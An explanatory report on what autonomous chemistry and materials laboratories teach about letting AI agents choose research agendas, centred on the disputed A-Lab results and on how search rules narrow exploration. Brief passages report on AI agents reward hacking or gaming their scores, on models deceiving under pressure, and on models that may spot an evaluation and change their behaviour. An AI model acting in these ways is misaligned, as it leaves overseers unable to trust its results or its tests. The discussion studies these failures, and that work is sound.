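# Lessons from autonomous laboratories for handing research agenda choice to AI systems

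## How an autonomous laboratory works and which choices can be handed over

In an autonomous laboratory, also called a self-driving or closed-loop laboratory, software picks the next experiment based on earlier results and machines carry it out. Chemists, materials scientists and biologists have built such laboratories for about two decades, mostly to find better materials, catalysts, proteins and drugs. More recently, AI researchers have similarly let AI agents choose and run experiments in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend.

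The choices people can hand over to an AI agent range from setting an oven temperature, which is a small part of a research programme, to deciding which problems deserve study and what would count as solving them, which amounts to controlling the agenda. Autonomous laboratories have a longer track record than agents that control the agenda, and some of their failures are well documented, so they are a natural place to look for evidence about how much to hand over.

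### The experimental loop

*What is missing in autonomous discovery* (Maffettone, Friederich and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes autonomous laboratories by who designs the experiments. An autonomous laboratory selects each experiment using the results it already has, whereas in high-throughput experimentation people often fix the whole set before the campaign starts. A laboratory is therefore not autonomous just because a robot does the pipetting from a list written by a chemist.

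Bread makes a simple example. Suppose a baker wants better loaves and owns a machine that can mix, prove and bake without help. The baker allows it to vary the oven temperature between 180 and 250 degrees and the rising time between one hour and six. A laser measures the height of each loaf. The loop then runs like this:

1. **Propose.** The software picks a combination, say 210 degrees and two hours.
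2. **Make.** The machine bakes the loaf.
3. **Measure.** The laser records a height of nine centimetres.
4. **Interpret.** The software updates a statistical model that predicts the height for every combination, along with how unsure each prediction is.
5. **Propose again.** A scoring rule, which specialists call an acquisition function, ranks the untried combinations, and the winner goes into the oven.

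Baking every combination in steps of five degrees and half an hour would take 165 loaves. A loop like this might come close to the best combination in thirty loaves, because it bakes few loaves with combinations that already look unpromising.

Real laboratories need steps and software that the bakery example doesn't show. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) lists a separate step in which the system translates its choice into a protocol the equipment can run. *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) divides the laboratory into automated instruments, AI, and orchestration software that coordinates the two and manages the data. It describes the first generation of these laboratories as narrow in scope and reliant on rules of thumb that people supplied.

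A system's search space is the set of experiments it can propose. In the bakery, the baker set the search space by choosing a range of temperatures and a range of times. The machine will never try rye flour or steam in the oven, however many rounds it runs, because both are outside that space.

### Four levels of choice

The baker made several decisions before baking the first loaf, and some mattered much more than the oven temperature. The table sorts such decisions into four levels, from narrowest to widest.

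| Level of choice | What the software picks | What a person still decides | In the bakery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Experimental conditions | Settings for a type of experiment that people have fixed | The experiment, the permitted ranges, the measurement and the goal | Temperature and rising time |
| 2. Individual experiments or hypotheses | Which experiment to run, or which explanation to test | The topic, the available actions and the goal | Whether to test the yeast or the flour as the cause of flat loaves |
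| 3. Research directions | Which lines of work to pursue and which to drop | The problem and the measure of success | Whether to spend the next six months on fermentation or on new grains |
| 4. The objective and the problem itself | What to study and what counts as success | Resources, outer limits and whether to act on the results | Whether to give up on height and aim for bread that keeps for a week |

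The two upper levels together make up agenda choice. The boundary between the second and third is blurry in practice, since a long enough run of individual experiments amounts to a direction. The boundary between the third and fourth is easier to see, because either a person or the software wrote down the score.

*Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (November 2026) describes a working example of the lower levels. An AI agent helped find the best oxidant for a chemical reaction, and the right amount of it, using an instrument that separates and identifies molecules. The agent ordered the measurements, interpreted them and flagged samples that the equipment had failed to transfer. Researchers approved the limits of the campaign beforehand, and the agent could not change them or access the instrument directly.

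Published scales of autonomy measure something slightly different from which choices can be handed over, and they disagree with each other. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) calls its fifth level "full autonomy", equates it with the autonomous laboratory, and gives as its example the A-Lab, a materials laboratory in Berkeley, California. *Perspectives for self-driving labs in synthetic biology* (2022) puts autonomous laboratories at level 3, and people still set the goals even at its level 5. A third scale, described in 2025 by SCI, a society for the chemical industry, requires robots at the upper levels to cope with unusual conditions and eventually maintain themselves. The roboticist Ron Alterovitz judged that most laboratories were at the first or second of that scale's five levels, and that none had reached the fourth.

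These scales mostly measure how often a person has to step in during the work. That is useful, but a laboratory can run for a month without intervention and still be working on a problem that a person chose, optimizing for a score that a person defined.

Two scales do treat the agenda separately. *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reserves its top level for "scientific-agenda agents" and places agents that close a physical experimental loop one level below. On King's scale, level 3 systems choose and run experiments within a predefined question, which corresponds to the two lower levels in the table. Level 4 systems formulate subsidiary questions within a broad domain that people have defined, and only level 5 systems identify important problems for themselves.

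### What people still do in 2026

The University of California, Berkeley and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory run the A-Lab. Its robots work past midnight with nobody in the room, mixing powders, baking them and scanning the products with X-rays, and each result informs the next experiment. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, from mid-2026, the A-Lab works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. The robots cannot always recover from a jammed rack or a spilled sample. When they stop, an alert wakes a graduate student, who logs in from bed and looks through the laboratory's cameras.

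At the A-Lab, an AI agent interprets results and proposes the next round of experiments, but people set the direction of inquiry and decide what to test next. Staff also free stuck robots and have to verify the results. Verification became pressing after outside researchers disputed the laboratory's early claims about new materials.

Other autonomous laboratories divide the work in much the same way. In *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs*, Canty, Bennett and colleagues expect users to select hypotheses, guide the learning and analyse the data. According to King's survey, people largely determine the instruments, materials, objective and permitted actions in advance. King adds that present systems rarely decide for themselves which scientific problems are important.

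### Four ways it can go wrong

The baker wanted good bread but asked for tall bread. Height is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the researchers want, and the gap between the two is *objective misspecification*. The loop makes the gap worse because it searches for anything that increases height, including a huge air pocket under the crust. Laboratories face this problem whenever the real goal is vague or slow to measure. Canty and colleagues give the example of "optimize for sustainability", which someone has to turn into toxicity scores, waste volumes or carbon footprints before software can use it. Some properties, such as stability in ordinary air, take years to observe, so laboratories substitute a quick measurement that has correlated with the slow one in the past. That correlation can fail on new materials, which are what discovery campaigns are meant to find. Researchers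 call it reward hacking when an AI agent raises its score in ways that do not serve the underlying goal.

*Narrowed exploration* means that experiments concentrate on a few regions or ideas while others go untried. If the scoring rule favours predicted success too heavily, the laboratory will keep running experiments close to its first good result. Ideas can narrow in the same way. King points out that training a model to predict existing scientific text rewards conformity with what scientists have already written, so a system that draws its hypotheses from the literature may reproduce the field's habits along with its knowledge. This narrowing is hard to notice from inside the loop because the score may keep rising.

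Another problem is *results that do not repeat*. Suppose one loaf rose because it sat in a hot spot in the oven. The software attributes its height to temperature and time, and picks the next loaves accordingly. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that one false observation can distort later decisions. Selecting the best result makes this worse, because the tallest of thirty loaves is usually also one of the luckiest. Baking it again in the same oven may not expose the error. King distinguishes a repeatable result, which comes out the same under essentially the same conditions, from a reproducible one, which also holds up when the operator, equipment or laboratory changes. According to Canty and colleagues, only a fraction of autonomous laboratories build in repeated validation experiments or report how repeatable their benchmark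 results are.

*Deskilling* is the loss of a human ability, or the failure to acquire it, because a machine does the task. A baker who has not touched dough for five years may no longer notice when it feels wrong, and an apprentice who started after the machine arrived never learned to. King expects the same to happen to junior scientists, who pick up judgement from routine work such as preparing samples and inspecting raw data. People practise less as the machine improves, but the cases still left to them are the unusual ones, which need the most skill.

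### Alignment research and the automated alignment researcher

Developers train an AI model on large amounts of text and then train it further towards the behaviour they want. The model often still behaves in ways they did not intend. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studies ten such failures. One is sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user believes something else. Another is deception, which the paper defines as stating, under pressure, something the model privately knows to be false. A third is answering confidently instead of signalling uncertainty.

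In a typical alignment experiment, a researcher measures how often a model misbehaves in one of these ways, changes the training, and measures again. The researcher also checks that the model has not become worse at arithmetic or at following instructions. A careful researcher then tests the model on a held-out benchmark, one that played no part in developing the method, to see whether the gain is real.

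An automated alignment researcher, or AAR, is an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses experiments of this kind. Chen and colleagues built theirs from Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. Each agent reads a survey of earlier work and a leaderboard of results, ranks a few candidate methods and writes up its first choice. After a monitoring program approves the code, the agent trains a small model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scores the trained model, and the result goes to a forum that the other agents can read. The agent repeats this loop for up to 48 hours. The loop is like the bakery's, but the levels of choice are different. People picked the ten failures and the benchmarks, while the agents could choose their own research directions, which puts them on the third level.

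One reason to automate technical AI safety research is that few people do it. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggests that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Chen and colleagues describe the researcher's time as the bottleneck, since someone has to propose each method, run it and check that the fix works elsewhere. They estimate that an AAR costs roughly $4 an hour to run, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers.

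The other reason is speed. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that the company's most advanced models already help develop their successors, and asks how alignment research can keep up. If AI speeds up building new models but not checking them, the checking falls behind.

Success in alignment research is hard to measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (*Automated alignment is harder than you think*, 2026) explain that researchers cannot directly measure the alignment of a sufficiently advanced system, because nobody can safely put it where it could do serious harm and wait to see what it does. Researchers have to rely on proxies such as honesty tests, and then judge what those proxies imply. The proxies cover some problems better than others. Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that some failures are so rare, or so recent, that no benchmark for them exists. An agent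 that can work only on benchmarked failures will not work on those.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute use the term *hard-to-supervise fuzzy task* for a task that lacks clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They count steering a body of research among these tasks, including deciding whether a direction is worth pursuing. If they are right, people choose research agendas unreliably and would also struggle to check an AI system's choices. Their sketch of a staged handover accordingly leaves targets and high-level directions with people at first.

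### What the record can support

A case is useful here only if outsiders can reconstruct who chose what, how the people involved measured success, what went wrong and how anyone found out. Few laboratories have left records that complete. The fullest records come from a handful of systems in chemistry and biology, some large studies of published science and of how automation affects skill, and the first experiments with AARs. Records also tend to be fuller where somebody complained, so they are better evidence of how failures happen than of how often they do.

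Alignment research differs from chemistry because an AI model may be able to recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour, whereas nature, as King puts it, is honest. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that saves an evaluation for hidden scheming under the file name "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model exactly what the researchers were looking for.

People have given most autonomous laboratories only the two lower levels of choice, so the evidence about those levels is direct, but lessons about agenda choice are partly inference. A badly chosen measure would probably do more damage if software also picked the research directions, because people would see fewer of the decisions that could reveal the problem. But hardly any physical laboratory has worked that way, let alone for long enough to show whether this happens.

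## The A-Lab and its disputed new materials

The A-Lab in Berkeley is one of the best publicly documented cases of an autonomous laboratory going wrong. In November 2023, its builders announced that it had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Outside chemists reviewed the published measurements and concluded that none of the materials were new. The builders corrected their paper in January 2026, but the two sides still describe the outcome differently.

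People kept most of the choices. They decided to look for new inorganic materials, wrote the filters that produced the list of targets, and set the threshold for success. The software chose ingredients and temperatures, analyzed the results, and decided when to give up on a target, so it operated at the two lower levels of choice. Human control of the agenda did not prevent the problem, which was in how the laboratory measured success.

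### How the A-Lab chose and judged its experiments

In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) took their targets from the Materials Project, an open database of crystals with computer-calculated properties. Many of these crystals have no reported synthesis. The database marks an entry as "theoretical" if it is missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, a catalogue of about 200,000 known structures. The team kept theoretical entries that were predicted to be stable or nearly stable, meaning that their atoms would release little or no energy by rearranging into other compounds. They cross-checked these predictions against a similar database from Google DeepMind.

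The paper, now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, lists the remaining filters in its methods section. The team excluded materials with fewer than three elements and anything radioactive, toxic or exceedingly rare. It then removed every composition found in a handbook of known substances or in a collection of recipes that software had extracted from more than 24,000 papers. That left 432 candidates. Calculations suggested that 146 of them would be stable in air, which mattered because the robots handle powders in the open. The team picked 58 of these whose ingredients were easy to get.

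For each target, a model trained on published recipes identified similar known materials and proposed up to five sets of ingredients, much as chemists often start by adapting a recipe for a related compound. A second model proposed the furnace temperature. Robots then weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and took an eight-minute X-ray scan.

If none of these recipes worked, a program called ARROWS3 took over. It assumes that solid powders mostly react two at a time. It reran the failed ingredients at a lower temperature to see which pairs reacted first, added those reactions to a shared list, and looked for ingredients that would avoid intermediate products so stable that little energy remains to drive the reaction on to the target.

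The synthesis of CaFe2P2O9, a calcium iron phosphate, shows ARROWS3 at its best. The first recipes formed two stable phosphates, which left only 8 millielectronvolts per atom to drive the final step. ARROWS3 then proposed a pairing of iron oxide and phosphate that the laboratory had not yet tried. This pairing formed a different intermediate, which left 77 millielectronvolts per atom, and the final powder contained 75% of the target. ARROWS3 stopped there because the target had passed the threshold of half the product by weight.

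Applying that threshold depended on software interpreting the X-ray scans correctly. A crystal scatters X-rays strongly at particular angles, so a scan of a powder shows a row of peaks. The positions of the peaks depend on the spacing of the atoms, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where. If the powder is a mixture, several rows of peaks overlap. The A-Lab used a neural network to identify the compounds in the mixture, choosing among the target and known compounds of the same elements. The team had no measured pattern for the target, so they simulated one from its calculated crystal structure.

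Another program then checked the network's answer by Rietveld refinement, in which a chemist or a computer simulates the pattern that a proposed mixture would produce and adjusts the details until the simulation matches the scan. This also estimates how much of each compound is present. Szymanski and colleagues explain in the supplement that they trained this program by rewarding it for reducing a single number, the overall gap between the simulated and measured patterns. They trained it on eight scans of one compound and tested it on three mixtures of two simple compounds, whereas some of the A-Lab's targets contained six elements.

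### The claim

The 2023 paper reported that the A-Lab had made 41 of its 58 targets (71%). Recipes based on the literature produced 35 of them, and the other six appeared only after ARROWS3 revised the recipe. Only 130 of the 355 recipes produced their target. Staff then reground and reheated some of the failed samples by hand and obtained two more compounds, bringing the total to 43.

If the materials were new, the A-Lab was extraordinarily fast. It appeared to be making more than two a day, while a chemist makes one or two in five years, according to Basita Das, a materials scientist at MIT quoted in Dairaghi's *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals*. According to the A-Lab paper, the team knew of no earlier reports of anyone making 52 of the 58 targets.

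### What outside chemists found

Soon after the paper came out, Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, complained on X of "very serious problems". According to Chemistry World (2024), Leslie Schoop, a materials chemist at Princeton, then contacted Palgrave and proposed a fuller analysis, and their groups went through the compounds together.

In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues reanalysed the A-Lab's X-ray data. They recovered the data by tracing the graphs in the A-Lab's supplement with digitising software, which they admit was far from ideal, and then ran their own refinements in the program the A-Lab had used. They claim that known materials explain the scans at least as well as the new materials the A-Lab reported, but they do not claim that their fits are definitive.

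The A-Lab classified 36 of the 43 compounds as making up more than half of their samples by weight. Leeman and colleagues found faults in 35 of those 36. They sorted the faults into four types, and many compounds had more than one.

| Fault | Compounds affected, out of 36 | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Very poor fit | 18 | The simulated pattern often misses strong peaks, so it is not evidence of the structure or the purity |
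| Structure swapped after the fact | 8 | The team fitted the scan with a different structure from the one predicted |
| No evidence of atomic ordering | 24 | A known material has the same atoms in a more random arrangement, and nothing in the scan rules it out |
| Already known | 3 | The catalogue of known structures already contained the compound |

Leeman and colleagues accepted that the A-Lab had made three compounds as predicted, a success rate of 5%. But they concluded that it had discovered nothing new, because others had reported all three between 2021 and 2023.

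Of the 36 compounds, only the calcium iron phosphate whose recipe ARROWS3 had worked out had no fault. Mineralogists described it as a natural mineral, crocobelonite, after the A-Lab team had submitted its paper, so it no longer counts as a discovery. Still, the campaign's best-supported result came from the part of the system that learned from its own experiments, which is a point in favour of the recipe search.

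### Mg3NiO4, worked through

Mg3NiO4, a compound of magnesium, nickel and oxygen, illustrates the most common fault, missing evidence of atomic ordering. Its metal atoms sit on a regular three-dimensional grid with oxygen in between, the same layout as table salt. Magnesium fills three-quarters of the metal positions and nickel fills the rest, and the two atoms are similar enough to swap places.

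The Materials Project predicted an ordered crystal, in which nickel occupies the same position in every group of four metal atoms. Chemists already knew of a disordered version, in which magnesium and nickel are arranged at random, because magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion. Both versions have the same formula, but only the ordered one would have been new.

X-ray diffraction can distinguish an ordered arrangement of atoms from a random one. The ordered arrangement has a repeating pattern that the random one lacks, which produces extra peaks, including one at an angle of about 21 degrees. The A-Lab's scan has no peak there.

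Leeman and colleagues also worked out how much nickel the crystal contained. The edge of the grid's repeating cube measures 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide and 4.172 in pure nickel oxide (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). In a random blend, the edge length falls between those values in proportion to the nickel content. The A-Lab's sample measured 4.203, so the nickel share was

(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26

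or about a quarter, as the recipe intended. The powder therefore had the right atoms in the right proportions on the right grid. It was still the familiar blend, because the missing peak rules out the orderly arrangement.

The A-Lab team claimed the ordered crystal in its paper, but the structure file published with the paper already showed the metals in random positions. The corrected supplement cites a 1992 study of these same blends. The distinction matters in practice because, as Leeman and colleagues note, ordering can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic behaviour.

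Other compounds were harder to judge because the A-Lab's X-ray scans could not have shown whether they were ordered or disordered. Five of the claimed materials contain lead and antimony and belong to the same family as Naples Yellow, an ancient pigment. Chemists had reported disordered versions of all five in the 1980s. In one of them, tin and antimony share the sites in question and scatter X-rays almost identically. The ordered and disordered versions would therefore give nearly the same scan, and a good match to one would be an equally good match to the other. For another compound, MgV4Cu3O14, the extra peak should appear at 9.3 degrees, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10 degrees.

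### The correction and the two figures of 36

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project with Yan Zeng, replied to Palgrave on LinkedIn in December 2023. He posted additional data and maintained that the A-Lab had made the compounds. According to Chemistry World, he accepted that a human could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve by itself.

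Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published a formal correction, *Author Correction*, on 19 January 2026. They wrote that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform and "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound, Zn2Cr3FeO8, because it had been in the training data by mistake. They also reanalysed the remaining 40 reported successes by hand, and reviewers checked this work. The reanalysis confirmed the platform's conclusion for 36 compounds and was inconclusive for four, because X-rays alone could not distinguish the target from other known compounds. The paper's title no longer includes the word "novel", but the copy in the PubMed Central archive still has a one-line summary announcing "41 novel compounds".

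Both sides now use the number 36, for different sets of compounds:

- **The critics' 36** starts from all 43 compounds, including the two that staff finished by hand, and leaves out seven that made up less than half of their samples: 43 − 7 = 36.
- **The correction's 36** starts from the 41 that the A-Lab made without that help, and leaves out the training-data error and the four inconclusive cases: 41 − 1 − 4 = 36.

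"Faults in 35 of 36" and "36 confirmed" are not opposite verdicts on one list. The critics' 36 include the two hand-finished compounds, so all seven that fell short of half by weight must have been among the 41 successes the paper originally announced.

Another table in the corrected supplement lists, for each target, earlier reports of the same or a closely related composition. Such reports exist for 44 of the 57 remaining targets, whereas the original statement was that 52 of 58 had none. Only six of those 44 are on the list of failed syntheses, compared with nine of the 13 without an earlier report. So the A-Lab succeeded mostly with targets that had an earlier report. That isn't surprising, since chemists had already made those compounds or similar ones, but it leaves little evidence that the system could make unfamiliar materials.

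### What the two sides still dispute

Much of the disagreement arises because the A-Lab team and its critics are asking different questions. The team asks whether the powder contained a material with the target's composition and basic structure. In its corrected paper, the team counts a disordered version of the target as a success, because computed databases represent every compound as ordered even when the real one is not. The critics ask whether the powder contained the predicted crystal, and whether that crystal was new to science. For Mg3NiO4, the same scan can support a yes to the team's question and a no to the critics'.

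The question of novelty is close to settled, because the team has withdrawn the claim that the materials were new to science and later work supports the critics' explanation. *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (2026) introduces a method for tracing an ordered crystal back to a known disordered relative. The method found such a relative in the experimental literature for 22 of the 35 reported A-Lab successes it was applied to. For 16 of those 22, it picked the same relative as Leeman and colleagues had. The method compares structures in databases, so its results are evidence about whether the materials were new, but not about what the A-Lab made.

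Counting a disordered version as a success is reasonable if the experiment was meant to test the recipe-writing software, because the software had to get the right elements to combine. It is harder to defend for the paper's other claim, that calculations can identify materials worth trying to make. The calculations were about the ordered crystal, and making a different one does little to confirm them. Leeman and colleagues reject this broader definition of success altogether.

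The two sides also disagree about what some of the powders contained. The corrected paper states that in all 36 confirmed cases, the scan can be explained satisfactorily only if the target is included. Leeman and colleagues had found preliminary matches to known materials for all 18 phosphates, and argued that at least 40 of the 43 scans could be read as showing that the target had not been made. The A-Lab team's reanalysis used better data than graphs traced from a supplement and had outside reviewers, but the team had a stake in the answer and relied on the same quick scans.

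New measurements would be more convincing than reinterpreting the old ones. Leeman and colleagues recommend measuring the chemical composition directly and studying single crystals where possible. Another group has worked out the structure of one of the disputed barium compounds and found that its atoms are arranged differently than predicted. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that the record supports the A-Lab's ability to run a campaign and use X-ray results to guide it, but that the claims about the materials' identity and novelty hold only in their corrected form.

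### How the errors got through

Leeman and colleagues blame a *positive testing strategy*, which means looking only for evidence that confirms a hypothesis. A laboratory trying to make a compound of three elements should also check whether simpler compounds of those elements, leftover ingredients or a known relative would explain the scan just as well. The A-Lab did part of this, since its neural network could select known compounds over the target. But the critics found that it did not explicitly compare the ordered target with its disordered relative, and most of the novelty claims depended on that comparison.

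The refinement program could not make up for this, because its reward was a proxy. A small overall gap between two curves usually accompanies a correct structure but doesn't establish one. A missing peak can invalidate a claim yet add no more to the gap than a slightly wrong peak shape that hardly matters. The program did what the team rewarded it for, but the reward was weak evidence for the paper's claims. This is objective misspecification in a physical laboratory. Nothing suggests that the program gamed its score, as some AI research agents in later cases did.

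People contributed to the failure too. When the automated fit was poor, staff took over the analysis. If they suspected that the atoms were disordered, they replaced the predicted structure with a disordered version and tried again. A good fit then counted as a success for the prediction, even though the earlier poor fit was evidence against it.

The test for novelty had a related weakness. The A-Lab counted a material as new if it was absent from both the catalogue of known structures and the recipe collections. But the Materials Project contains no disordered compounds, and Leeman and colleagues point out that the catalogue lacks many that chemists have reported. A known disordered material could therefore appear on the target list as an ordered one that nobody had made. The match can also be hard to spot because the formulas may be written differently. For example, the A-Lab's Ba2ZrSnO6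 has the same proportions of atoms as BaSn0.5Zr0.5O3, which chemists had described by 1996.

The other filters probably made this worse. They selected materials that should be stable, survive in air and form from common ingredients in an ordinary furnace, and chemists have long made materials this way. When such a material is missing from a database, the most likely reason may be that the database has it in another form or that its compilers missed the report.

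Errors in reading the scans could also affect the choice of experiments. ARROWS3 built a list of 88 reactions during the campaign and used it to skip experiments whose outcomes it could already infer. The critics dispute two of the listed products, KMn3O6 and Ba2ZrSnO6. They think the first was probably a known layered material. By their reading, the second sample was 44% a known barium tin oxide, 21% the known disordered relative of the target, and the rest unreacted ingredients. Szymanski and colleagues expected incomplete identification only to make the search less efficient. That may be right for these two entries, since neither side has traced a bad experiment to them.

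The software stopped working on a target once it concluded that the target made up most of the powder, so it ran no further experiments that might have shown this conclusion was wrong. When it wrongly concluded that a target was absent, it ran another experiment, which gave it a chance to find the error. False successes were therefore less likely to be corrected than false failures, and the remaining errors tended to make the laboratory look more successful than it was.

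Because people had chosen the A-Lab's targets, a false success affected one compound and perhaps a few later recipes. The error could spread further if software used the same results to choose what to study next. Recorded success rates would be high among materials whose ordered and disordered versions are hard to tell apart, which would favor choosing more of them. This is an inference from how the loop worked, because the A-Lab never had that much control.

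AI agents built on newer technology can make a similar mistake. *Divergent strategies and convergent outcomes in autonomous materials discovery* (2026) describes agents searching a database for high-performing materials. At least ten of them noticed that the top candidate had odd features, including exposed copper atoms and a very large amount of empty space. They decided that these features explained its excellent score and did not question the structure. One agent correctly calculated that the copper atoms carried a charge of +8, then balanced it with negative groups that were not in the file. Repeating the calculation would not have fixed the error, which was in the database that all the agents shared.

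### How long it took to put right

The laboratory work took 17 days, much less time than the review and correction that followed. The journal accepted the manuscript almost five months after receiving it. Palgrave raised concerns soon after publication, and the full critique appeared in March 2024. The correction came almost 26 months after the original paper, and until then readers of the article still saw the claim that the A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds.

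The laboratory's routine monitoring was not designed to catch this kind of error. Its builders tracked mechanical and communication faults over 2,455 samples and found an average fault rate of about 3.9%. But a robot can deliver every crucible to the right place while the software misidentifies what is inside. Repeating runs matters a great deal for the robot scientists in later cases, but it would not have exposed this error either, because the same powder would have gone through the same analysis and probably received the same label.

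Outsiders found the errors because they knew the chemistry and because the team had published its graphs and structure files, which gave them more to examine than success rates alone would have. Palgrave told Chemistry World that the automated refinement was at "completely novice human level". Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, thought the approach was interesting and worth publishing, but said that a knowledgeable human was still needed to work out what the laboratory had made.

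The Berkeley group has since changed how it analyses scans. *Dara* (2025) presents software that considers several explanations for a pattern instead of settling on one, and its developers compared it with human analysis. Dairaghi reports that the group's updated process sends ambiguous results to a human expert. This should catch more errors, but it takes up expert time. Leeman and colleagues had warned that if people still do the slowest step, a robotic laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one.

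## A robot chemist and an AI agent searching a space people chose

The A-Lab's software misjudged what the laboratory had made. But a laboratory that interprets every result correctly can still search in the wrong places, or in too few. Where it searches depends on the rule that picks each experiment and on the limits that people set beforehand. Both matter in two well-documented projects. In one, a mobile robot in Liverpool searched for better ways to make hydrogen. In the other, an AI agent designed recipes for producing protein.

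### The Liverpool robot

Chemists at the University of Liverpool wanted to produce hydrogen from water with better photocatalysts, which are materials that use light to drive a chemical reaction. They used a robot that moves freely around the laboratory to do the researcher's work, rather than automating each instrument. In *A mobile robotic chemist* (2020), Burger, Maffettone, Gusev and colleagues report that the robot worked on its own for eight days and ran 688 experiments. The best mixtures it found were six times as active as the ones it started with.

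The search had ten variables, far too many to try every combination. Just five settings per variable would give 5¹⁰ mixtures, or nearly ten million. At 86 experiments a day, the robot would need more than 300 years to test them all.

The software chose only mixtures of ingredients that people had selected, so this was the lowest level of choice. The search sorted the helpful ingredients from the harmful ones, but the researchers say it made no use of chemical theory and could not go beyond the ingredients on its list. The sixfold gain is the improvement of the best mixtures over the starting ones, not over what a chemist would have found in 688 attempts.

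### How the software picks the next experiment

The robot's software used Bayesian optimization, which Maffettone and colleagues call the most widely used decision-making method in autonomous laboratories. The method has two parts, a surrogate model and an acquisition function.

The *surrogate model* is a statistical stand-in for the real experiment. For every candidate, it predicts an average result, m, and an uncertainty, s. One common type, the Gaussian process, assumes that similar mixtures give similar results, so its uncertainty is small near mixtures the laboratory has tested and grows with distance from them. Another type, the random forest, consists of many decision trees, each trained on a slightly different sample of the data. The average of their predictions is m, and the spread is s.

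The acquisition function, the scoring rule from the bakery example, combines these two numbers. A standard version is

score = m + k·s

where k is a number that people usually fix in advance. It sets how much credit a candidate gets for being uncertain. Suppose the model predicts a decent result for candidate A and is fairly sure of it, but predicts a worse result for candidate B and is much less sure:

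| Candidate | m | s | Score if k = 1 | Score if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 10 | 13 |

The laboratory runs A when k = 1 and B when k = 2. The choice switches at k = 1.5, where both score 11.5. Specialists call choosing A exploitation, because it uses what the model already predicts, and choosing B exploration.

### How a search narrows

Suppose that B would give a result of 12, which is well above the model's prediction but still possible given its uncertainty. With k = 1, the laboratory runs A and gets about 10. This reduces the model's uncertainty about mixtures similar to A. It might predict 10.2 for one of them, with an uncertainty of 0.5, for a score of 10.7. B still scores 10, because nobody has tested anything like it. The laboratory runs the variation on A, then another, and the best result rises slowly. It will test B only when every remaining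 variation on A scores below 10, and the budget may run out before then.

An overconfident model has the same effect. Suppose the model understates every uncertainty by half, so that s is 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B. With k = 2, A now scores 11 and B scores 10, the same as with k = 1 and correct uncertainties. The software then doesn't explore, even though the researchers think they have told it to.

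In this case, one badly set number is enough to narrow exploration within a single laboratory. Exploration can also narrow across whole scientific fields and groups of AI research agents, but the causes there are harder to isolate.

### Searches compared with random choice

To test how well these searches work, researchers need a dataset in which someone has already measured every candidate. They hide the results, let the software uncover them one at a time, and compare its progress with picking at random.

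*Benchmarking the acceleration of materials discovery by sequential learning* (Rohr, Stein and colleagues, 2020) did this with catalysts for producing oxygen from water. The study used four datasets, each with 2,121 combinations of metal oxides, and counted the best 21 in each as good. Its scoring rule, λm + (1 − λ)s, ranks candidates in the same order as m + k·s with k = (1 − λ)/λ. A λ of 0.5 therefore corresponds to k = 1, and a λ of 1 corresponds to k = 0, where uncertainty has no effect on the ranking.

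How much the searches helped depended heavily on the goal. They were routinely 3 to 10 times as fast as random choice at finding *all* the good catalysts, and up to about 20 times as fast in the best settings. They helped less with finding *any one* good catalyst. About one candidate in a hundred is good, so roughly 70 random picks give an even chance of finding one, and a surrogate model needs between 10 and 100 results before its predictions are very useful.

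The third goal was a model that could predict the performance of every untested catalyst. Searches that gave any weight to predicted performance did worse than random choice at this, whatever the budget, because they avoided the poor regions and so learned little about them. Pure exploration, which always picks the most uncertain candidate, beat random choice, but only after 300 to more than 1,000 measurements, a large share of the dataset.

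Some settings did far worse than random selection. Pure exploration slowed the search for good catalysts, and in the worst cases the measures of gain fell well below 0.05, where 1 means no better than random. Picking purely by predicted performance was not the best setting for any goal. Equal weights worked well for finding good catalysts. Rohr and colleagues add that random forests and similar models tend to give uncertainty estimates that are too low, so the overconfidence in the worked example is a practical problem.

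Whether narrowing matters also depends on the goal. In one of the four datasets, the 21 best catalysts were spread over six different combinations of metals. A search that settled on the first of these combinations it found would have found a good catalyst but missed most of the others. That might not matter to someone who needs one working catalyst, but it would matter a lot to someone who wants to know why these catalysts work. Maffettone and colleagues point out that the ultimate aim of experiments is usually knowledge, while autonomous laboratories are mainly good at finding optima.

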